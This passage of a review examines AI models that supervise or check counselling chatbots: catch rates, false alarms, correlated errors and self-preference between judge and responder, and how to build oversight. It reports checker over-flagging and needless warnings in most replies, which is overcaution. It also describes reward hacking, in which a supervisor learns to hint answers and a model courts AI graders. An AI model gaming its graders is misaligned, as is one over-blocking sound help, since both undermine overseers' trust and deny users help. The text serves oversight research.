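| DeepSeek-V3 | 52% | 97% | 61% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 94% | 59% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 44% | 94% | 60% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 23% | 61% | 55% | 4% |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 27% | 85% | 58% | 8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 51% | 92% | 62% | 12% |
| Qwen3 14B, trained | 53% | 97% | 61% | 15% |

The models achieved catch rates above 90% by flagging a lot of sentences. Dialogues had about 2.7 labelled sentences on average, so the trained Qwen3 14B's rates imply roughly 2.6 correct flags and 1.7 false ones per dialogue. A novice who acted on all this feedback would often be correcting sentences that were sound.

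Strong and weak models also have similar figures in the second and third columns. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with no training for the task, found as many errors as Claude Sonnet 4 and was right about as often when it flagged something. A reviewer who flagged everything the counsellor said would find 100% of the errors, and its share of correct flags would equal the share of sentences labelled as errors. If most of these models came close to doing that, they would all get similar figures, as they did. The false alarm rate would show whether they did, since it is 100% for a reviewer who flags everything.

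The models differ more in how well they name the mistake. Guessing among 16 equally common categories would be right about 6% of the time, and the best models were right a little over half the time. Training helped Llama most, raising its score from 29% to 44%. All these models are now far behind the best available, so newer ones may well do better.

Training improved Qwen3 8B's feedback more than its ability to identify errors. It named the right type of error in 27% of dialogues after training, up from 23%, while a score for how closely its feedback matched the wording of the reference feedback rose from 15 to 57 out of 100. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, also chose the trained version's feedback over the untrained version's, and two psychology experts mostly agreed with those choices.

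### Rewarding a supervisor for its student's progress

A supervisor trained to copy reference feedback learns what good feedback looks like. In their revised version, Xu and colleagues add a second stage of training to teach it which feedback helps. They give a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, a dialogue and ask it to find and classify the error. The weak model then reads the supervisor's explanation and tries again. The supervisor earns a reward if the second attempt is better and the explanation didn't reveal the answer.

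In the dialogue about the client's family, the weak model might pick the question about sleep as the mistake. Telling it "the second reply is the mistake" would correct that answer but teach it nothing. A useful explanation might be that comforting someone before finding out what she means can stop her from telling you. If the weak model then picks the reassurance, the supervisor gets its reward. Training compares several explanations of the same dialogue and makes the supervisor more likely to write explanations like those that earned more than the group's average reward.

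The weak model is frozen and doesn't learn from one dialogue to the next, so any improvement must come from the explanation it has just read. This keeps earlier learning from affecting the reward, but the weak model only has to find an error in a dialogue it has already seen. Human supervisors hope that a trainee who has understood one mistake will avoid it with a different client, which is harder. Xu and colleagues could test for this kind of transfer by giving the weak model the explanation and then a new dialogue containing the same type of error.

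The rule against giving away the answer is also hard to enforce. An explanation can identify the sentence without quoting it, for instance by mentioning "family" when only one reply contains that word. A supervisor trained for long enough on this reward would probably learn to give such hints. The researchers also need the labels to tell whether the weak model has improved, so any wrong label rewards the supervisor for teaching the wrong lesson.

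Xu and colleagues report that the extra stage made the supervisor better at detecting breaches, and that a simulated novice counselled better with the supervisor's guidance than without it. When they removed parts of the method, they found that the targeted data, the reward for teaching and the refinement of the feedback each contributed.

### Six students and their confidence

The human test involved only six graduate students in counselling psychology, all with less than ten hours of clinical experience. Each held a 15-minute text conversation with a virtual client, rated their confidence in eight skills, read the supervisor's feedback, reflected for five minutes, and rated themselves again. Confidence rose in all eight skills, most in giving direct guidance and setting goals.

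Nobody measured whether the students counselled any better. Since therapists judge their own work so poorly, a rise in confidence is weak evidence of improved skill. There was also no comparison group that spent five minutes reflecting without feedback. And it isn't obvious that confidence should go up, since a student who has just learned that she talked over a hint about suicide might reasonably feel less sure of herself for a while.

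### What planting errors leaves out

When errors are planted in a dialogue, the labels can miss other errors the model makes. For example, a model told to be culturally insensitive may also give hasty reassurance. If a supervisor model flags the reassurance, it has found a real error, but the scoring counts it as a false alarm. Some of the roughly 40% of flags that seemed mistaken may be of this sort. The psychologists' criteria covered the feedback, such as whether it was supportive and practical, not whether the labels included every mistake in the dialogue. Asking clinicians to mark a few hundred dialogues without seeing the labels would show how many errors the labels miss.

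The answer key also came from a model that had been told what to look for. This makes labels easy to produce, but it also makes the errors seem easier to recognise than they are. Most readers could pick out the offending sentence if they were told to look for "cultural insensitivity", but a supervisor reading a real session doesn't know whether it contains any errors.

About 94% of the dialogues in this dataset contain an error, because only one of the 16 categories is exemplary practice. The error is usually repeated, because the novice was told to keep making it. A model could therefore report a breach in every dialogue and seldom be wrong. A trainee who commits one breach in 20 sessions would be a much harder test, because a model that reports breaches this readily would raise so many false alarms that the real breach would be hard to find.

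Finally, the clients were simulated. DeepSeek-V3 generated the dialogues, and a version of the same model later found more of the errors than any other model not trained for the task, though only by a few points. It may be a good reviewer, or it may be better at finding the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Real clients also react to a hurtful remark in ways a simulated client may not, such as agreeing politely and then not returning for another session.

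### Using feedback to revise a counsellor's replies

In Xu's study, the supervisor's student stood in for a human trainee. *Ψ-ARENA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used supervision to improve the counselling model itself. Eight language models each counselled 100 virtual clients for 25 rounds. GPT-4o played the clients, then scored every session three times, as the client, as a supervisor and as the counsellor. It also wrote feedback on the weak replies. The counselling model reflected on this feedback and rewrote its replies, and GPT-4o then scored the new versions.

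GLM-4-Plus gained the most, with its share of passing sessions rising from 39% to 94%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained less because it had started at 84%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weakest models, seemed unable to make much use of the feedback. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a supervisor's advice helps most when a counsellor is good enough to apply it but still has a lot to correct.

These gains may be overstated. GPT-4o both wrote the advice and scored the revised replies, so a counselling model could improve its score simply by following that advice. Zhu and colleagues found that two graduate students with a background in psychology ranked four of the models in much the same order as GPT-4o did, but the four didn't include GLM-4-Plus. Rewriting a reply with the criticism at hand is also easier than replying well to the next client, which is what supervision is meant to help a counsellor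 do.

Either the definition of an overall pass or the reported pass rates must be wrong. A session is supposed to pass overall only if it passes on all three scales, so the overall rate can't be higher than the lowest of the three. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 72% of sessions on the client's scale, 47% on the supervisor's and 77% on the counsellor's, but 84% overall. GLM-4-Plus passed only 14% on the supervisor's scale before it received any feedback, but 39% overall.

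### Checking chatbots that talk to people in distress

Many people now discuss their mental health with chatbots. In 2026, several groups tested models as safety checkers for these conversations, where the counsellor is also a model, and used clinicians' judgments as the standard for scoring the checkers.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at varying risk of suicide. Three experienced clinicians rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human help. Four language models then rated the conversations using the same form. As in newer versions of ENACT, the worst thing the chatbot did determined its rating on each point, so a kind tone couldn't make up for never asking about suicide.

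The main model judge agreed with the clinicians' majority view at 0.81, on a scale like kappa's, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77. The higher figure doesn't show that the model is better than a clinician, because a majority of three is easier to agree with than a single rater. When Bentley and colleagues counted the model as one more rater, agreement in the group was 0.76, almost the same as without it. On this form, the model was about as consistent with the clinicians as another clinician would be.

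In the same study, when most clinicians thought the chatbot's behaviour had a high potential for harm, the four judges gave the same rating between 77% and 85% of the time, which is close to a catch rate for the most serious failings. Agreement was better when users were at imminent risk and spoke openly than when the signs were fainter, though these subgroups were small. The simulated users may have made the task easier, since clinicians found their speech only somewhat realistic and often repetitive.

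Bentley and colleagues advise against letting a model judge its own conversations. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians most closely on chats where GPT-4o had been the chatbot (0.92). The clinicians also agreed with one another most closely on those chats, so the chats may simply have been easier to rate.

A checker can also fail to apply a fact that it identifies correctly when asked about it directly. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, worked with two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology to write four rules for chatbots' replies. One requires a crisis resource, such as the US crisis line 988, when a user may be in danger. They then used Llama 3.3 70B to check 294 replies against the rules. Of these, 65 contained 988 or 911, but the model flagged 55 of those 65 for lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers asked the same model only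 whether the reply contained a crisis resource, it correctly identified one in 54 of the 55.

Asking the model to give its reasons made almost no difference. It gave the same verdicts every time the researchers repeated the test, even when it was making an obvious mistake. One plausible explanation is that the model judged whether the user's message called for a crisis line but did not check the reply.

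Lyu and colleagues built an alternative in which the model only answers 15 factual questions about the conversation. A text search finds the crisis numbers, and a fixed program applies the clinicians' rules. This design can't make the mistake about 988, and when it blocks a reply, anyone can see which fact and rule were responsible. But it treats any uncertain fact as a danger sign. Clinicians labelled 13 replies as breaking the crisis rule, and each method caught 11 of them. The model alone wrongly flagged 23 of the 81 other replies (28%), while the rule-based method wrongly flagged 39 (48%). Even the model alone, which did better, was right in only about a third of its flags. With just 13 violations, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 58% to 96%.

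Small changes in wording also made the system block more requests. After the team revised the rules and reworded the questions, the share of borderline but mostly harmless requests it blocked rose from 6% to 16%, mainly because of the new questions. The system left only 56 of 500 replies unchanged and added a line recommending professional help to 364. Users who see that line in most replies will probably stop reading it. Lyu and colleagues say the system isn't ready for public use.

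They also describe CounselBench, a comparison of models' answers to mental health questions, in which model judges tended to overrate the answers and missed many safety concerns that mental health professionals had raised. Bentley's judges may have done better because they had a detailed form that listed each failing to look for.

Lyu's methods assess one message and one reply at a time, so they can miss a risk that builds up gradually. A user might say on Monday that he has given away his dog and on Thursday that he feels peaceful at last. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026), annotators judged each turn in light of everything said before it, and in that context the second remark would be alarming. Muse and McManus's experts wanted raters to know the case for the same reason.

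At least one company already runs a separate checker while people are using its chatbot. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a fast program that scans users' messages to Ash, a mental health chatbot, and flags any that might suggest a risk of suicide. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and filters out false alarms. If it confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, regardless of what the chatbot says, and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns.

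Dividing the work this way is a sensible response to the over-flagging in Xu's and Lyu's studies, but each stage can miss real cases. If the first stage caught 95% of risky messages and the second confirmed 90% of those, together they would catch about 86%. The language model checks only the messages the first program flags, so improving it can't raise the total above 95%.

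## What carries over to a model that checks a weaker model

Suppose a company runs a small, cheap language model (the responder) that talks to people about their worries, and has a larger one (the supervising model) read its replies and flag the harmful ones. This is much like a training clinic, but not every finding about human supervisors applies. Trainees hide mistakes because they fear a bad evaluation, and supervisors may score generously because they like their trainees. Each finding carries over only if something in the models has the same effect as its cause in people.

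### What a full transcript solves

Trainees often withhold things from their supervisors and pick which recordings to submit. A responder can't choose what the supervising model reads, because the company's software passes on whole conversations, word for word. Withholding, forgetting and hand-picked recordings therefore matter much less. The supervising model can also check whether the responder ever went back to something the user mentioned at the start, which a supervisor who watches four five-minute segments can't do.

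A text chat has no tone of voice, so its transcript doesn't leave any out, but the reviewer also has fewer clues. A supervisor who hears a client say "It's fine. I'm used to it" in a flat voice has a reason to worry, but when a user types the same words, the only hint is "used to it".

A transcript also leaves out anything that wasn't typed in that conversation, just as the video couldn't show that Foskett's student Alex already knew a client. A user may have told the chatbot last month that he had stopped taking his medication. If the company deletes old conversations to protect privacy, the supervising model can't see that message, just as an outside rater who hears only session nine doesn't know what was said in session three.

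Human reviewers get tired, and many hold back criticism. A model doesn't tire, and the company can instruct it to report every problem it finds. That makes its reports more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. The model that overlooked crisis numbers in Lyu and colleagues' test made the same mistakes each time they repeated the test.

### A preference for similar models

Supervisors often score therapists higher than independent judges do, and loyalty is one likely reason. Language models don't spend months working with a trainee, but earlier studies found that they rate their own output too highly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested whether models also overrate other models that make mistakes similar to their own (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025).

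To do this, they needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise simply because both models are accurate. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match on 82%. If their results actually match on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to 100%, so the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, works the same way, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes into account the probability each model gave to each option.

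Nine models judged whether 39 models had answered exam questions correctly, without seeing an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of .84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models tend to resemble a good judge, but correlations of .35 to .65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

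When a model passes an error it would have made itself, the result resembles loyalty but needs a different remedy. A supervisor who likes her trainee may hear a mistake and let it go, so a clinic can give the recording to someone who doesn't know the trainee. A model that would have given the same wrong answer is unlikely to flag it, even if the company hides which model wrote it. A closer human comparison is the two raters in Dimidjian's depression trial, who agreed almost perfectly until an outside expert joined them.

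### How a shared error gets past a stronger reviewer

A shared error is a mistake that the responder and the reviewer both tend to make, so the reviewer does not flag it. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often models give the same wrong answer in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used leaderboard results for 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

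Suppose a weak model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 400 wrong. A stronger model reviews the weak model's answers by answering the same questions and flagging every answer that differs from its own. The stronger model gets 200 wrong, but 150 of these are among the weak model's 400, because some questions are hard for both.

| | Models choose the same wrong option 33% of the time | Models choose the same wrong option 60% of the time |
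|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer passes | 50 | 90 |
| Errors the reviewer flags | 350 | 310 |
| Catch rate | 88% | 78% |
| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 50 | 50 |
| Weak model's accuracy according to the reviewer | 60% | 64% |

The weak model's true accuracy is 60%, so shared errors both lower the catch rate and make the model look more accurate than it is. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in the real data when they used the most accurate model from each company as a judge. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

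Choosing a reviewer from another company may help only a little. On the leaderboard with 71 models, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 points, and higher accuracy raised it by 5. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, even when comparing only models from different developers.

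Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count their agreement as a shared error. Exam questions also differ greatly from counselling, and newer models outperform all of those tested. But if mistakes keep becoming more alike as models improve, newer reviewers will share more errors with the models they check.

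Comparisons between existing models can't prove that likeness causes the misses, since similar models may differ from others in many ways. An experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues, described in MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), comes closer. They used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. They trained oracles on two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle under-detected the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. The researchers found the same pattern with 20 models that had secret words. The oracles' blind spots clearly followed from what the researchers had built into them, though reading a model's internal activity isn't the same as reviewing its replies.

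### Ten thousand replies

Suppose the responder sends 10,000 replies, of which 500 are harmful. A supervising model that catches 80% of the harmful replies flags 400 and misses 100. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags 475 of the 9,500 sound replies.

Now suppose half of the 500 harmful replies come from a misconception both models share, such as the belief that warm reassurance is a good answer to a hint about suicide. The supervising model flags none of those 250 replies and 80% of the other 250, so its overall catch rate falls to 40%.

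| | 80% catch rate | 40% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Harmful replies missed | 100 | 300 |
| Sound replies flagged | 475 | 475 |
| All flags | 875 | 675 |
| Share of flags that are right | 46% | 30% |

The company sees only the flags, and a worse reviewer raises fewer of them. If the company switched to a supervising model that shared the misconception, flags would drop from 875 to 675, and a manager could easily conclude that the responder had improved.

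To find out what the supervising model misses, clinicians could read a random sample of the replies it passed. In a sample of 500, they would find on average five or six harmful replies if the model has the higher catch rate, and about 16 if it has the lower one. Planting errors, as Xu and colleagues did, is less useful here because a model can make an error on request only if it has some idea of what the error is. Planted errors are therefore likely to leave out the misconceptions that the models share.

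Adding a second supervising model helps much only if it misses different harmful replies from the first. If it also catches 80% of harmful replies, and its misses are unrelated to the first model's, the two together miss 20 harmful replies instead of 100. But if both share the responder's misconception, adding the second model reduces the misses only from 300 to 260. It would also roughly double the number of sound replies flagged, assuming the two models' false alarms are unrelated.

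### Whether a stronger model is a better reviewer

Experience adds little to the accuracy of clinicians' judgments, and trained students rated simple role-plays much as experts did. General ability seems to matter more for models. In Goel and colleagues' analysis, the responder's true accuracy influenced Qwen2.5-72B's marks about twice as much as Qwen2.5-7B's, though similarity to the responder still influenced both models' marks.

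More ability doesn't help equally with every task, though. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) describe how a model's skill at a reviewing task depends on its general ability. Below some level of ability, the model can't do the task at all. Above that level, its skill rises steadily until it has mastered the task and further ability adds nothing. When they tested models as judges of debates on four sets of questions, stronger models were better judges on three sets but hardly better on the fourth.

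Those judges listened to debaters arguing for opposite answers. An ordinary responder isn't trying to win an argument, so the exact slopes may not carry over, but the general pattern is still useful. Checking whether a reply contains a crisis number probably takes so little ability that a small model could do it as well as a large one, but judging whether a reassuring sentence closed off a conversation about suicide probably takes much more.

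Strong models can also do badly at judgments that nobody can check against a result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs of proposals that experienced researchers had already scored. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. The margin of error for each model was about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models at practical tasks.

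The comparison with people is less fair than it looks, because the researchers could revise their scores after discussing them in pairs and the models could not. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion, which raised agreement to 68%, and dropped pairs with similar scores, which raised it to 77%. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, an author accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. A reader also objected that the models had done little thinking and couldn't search the web. With more computing time, Fable 5 improved but the other models didn't.

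Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, choosing correctly 69% of the time. If these 74 are among the 92 pairs, it chose correctly on only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question. A therapy rater makes a similar mistake by rewarding a therapist for following an agenda that missed the client's main problem.

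Models do much better when they can see the results of their choices. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design experiments, read the results and design more. The best human expert used 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37).

Clinicians gain so little from experience because they seldom find out whether they were right, and the contrast between the two tests is similar. Reviewing a counselling chatbot involves both kinds of judgment. Anyone can check whether a reply mentions a crisis line, but a company may never learn whether the user felt dismissed.

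Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, but it is a reason not to choose a supervising model by its mathematics or coding scores. A reviewer also needn't be stronger overall than the model it checks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points to many small, specialised models whose feedback improved a strong model in some respect.

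### Rubrics and scored examples

People learn a rating scale through workshops and practice. A company can give a supervising model a written rubric and examples scored by clinicians. The company can then correct a misunderstanding by editing the rubric, without bringing every rater back for another workshop.

A rubric can also help with errors that both models make, because it brings in knowledge from outside them. If clinicians write in the rubric that reassuring the user before asking about suicide is an error, the supervising model can flag such a reply even if it would have written the same thing itself. This only works for errors that somebody has written down, and only if the model applies the rule properly, which the model in Lyu and colleagues' test often failed to do.

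Scored examples may be better for correcting leniency. The unsupervised students in Potsdam were mainly too generous, and the right examples might show a similarly lenient model what deserves a 3. Kim and colleagues advise checking each combination of judge and responder against known answers, because the inflation depends on both. The company would therefore have to repeat the check whenever it updated either model. Even then, adjusting the average score wouldn't reveal which harmful replies the supervising model had passed.

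### Blocking, revising and retraining

A human supervisor depends on the trainee to use the feedback with the next client. A supervising model's feedback can have a more direct effect, because the company can use it to block a reply, have the responder rewrite the reply, or retrain the responder.

Blocking a reply prevents harm that a human supervisor could only hear about afterwards. If a responder offers a lonely user a secret friendship, the supervising model can block the offer before the user sees it. But with a false alarm rate of 5%, it would also block 475 sound replies in 10,000, and some of the people waiting for them would be in distress. It would also have to decide before seeing the user's reaction, which often reveals that a reply was hurtful.

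Rewriting a reply keeps the conversation going but corrects only that reply. The weaker model may make the same mistake with the next user, whereas a trainee might have learned from it. This matters less than it would in a clinic because the supervising model can check every conversation, but errors it doesn't recognise will keep reaching users.

Retraining is the closest to teaching, because it changes how the responder behaves in later conversations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop ways of training models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced these behaviours, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents hadn't trained for, to longer conversations, and to models up to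 4.7 times larger. However, the agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks, which don't exist for most of the subtle mistakes a counsellor can make.

Without such a benchmark, the company would have to rely on the supervising model's flags, and retraining on them could make the responder worse. In the example with the 40% catch rate, 475 of the 675 flagged replies were sound, so the responder would learn to avoid many good replies. If the company also used unflagged replies as examples of good practice, they would include 300 harmful ones, and each round of training would strengthen the shared misconception. A model can also resemble the students who ask how to pass the CTS. Mowshowitz writes that Astra seems "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wants.

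Goel and colleagues' results suggest that a supervising model helps a responder improve most when the two make different mistakes. They trained larger models on answers from smaller models that had already been trained on the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the smaller models' 79.2%. The larger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the smaller models' (r = −.85 between similarity and improvement). Much of this correlation arose because the smaller models' lead varied across tasks, but a correlation of −.35 remained after the researchers controlled for that.

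### Whether to rely on the supervising model

The best argument for relying on a supervising model is that usually nobody else will read the replies. Even a model that catches only 40% of harmful replies finds 200 of them in 10,000 replies. Clinicians could check its 675 flags and dismiss the false alarms far more easily than they could read all 10,000. Working with an imperfect model can also improve people's judgment. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who could consult an unreliable chatbot did much better on difficult tasks than either the chatbot alone or people without it.

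The best argument against relying on a supervising model is that its misses follow a pattern. When a tired human supervisor overlooks a hint about suicide, another supervisor may catch the next one. But if the responding model answers such hints with reassurance and the supervising model rates that as correct, the same harm can happen to every user who drops a hint, with no flag to warn the company.

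A company that has a reviewer may also become careless about the responder. Suppose it would otherwise have paid for a better model that gave 200 harmful replies in 10,000. If it instead uses the cheap model that gives 500 and relies on the supervising model to catch them, 300 still reach users at the 40% catch rate, which is more than the better model would have given without review.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses. A supervising model can be useful for finding harmful replies even if many of its flags are wrong. It is much less useful for showing that the replies it passes are safe, unless someone has measured how many harmful replies it misses from the particular model it is checking.

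### What the four views would recommend

People who value recordings because trainees miss things would want the supervising model to read every conversation in full. They would also want clinicians to read some of the conversations the model approved, since it can miss things too.

Supporters of case discussion would want to know more than the transcript shows. They might have the responder ask the user what "I'm used to it" means, instead of leaving the supervising model to guess. They might also have the supervising model ask the responder to explain its reply. The explanation could suggest where to look, but it shouldn't be taken at face value, since therapists' accounts of their own sessions can be inaccurate. Supporters would also worry that users will say less if they know someone else is reading, since some patients declined to join Bergvall and colleagues' study because of the recording.

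Those who prefer an outside judge would choose a supervising model from a different developer, but they should also test whether its mistakes differ from those of the weaker model. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

Clinicians who see judging therapy as a skill would choose the supervising model by how well it judges conversations that experts have already marked. They would leave ambiguous cases to an experienced person, and TASTE gives some support for that caution.

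A company can combine most of these recommendations, but if it can follow only one, it should have clinicians review a random sample of the replies that the supervising model passed. Without that review, the company can't tell whether the model is missing 100 harmful replies or 300.
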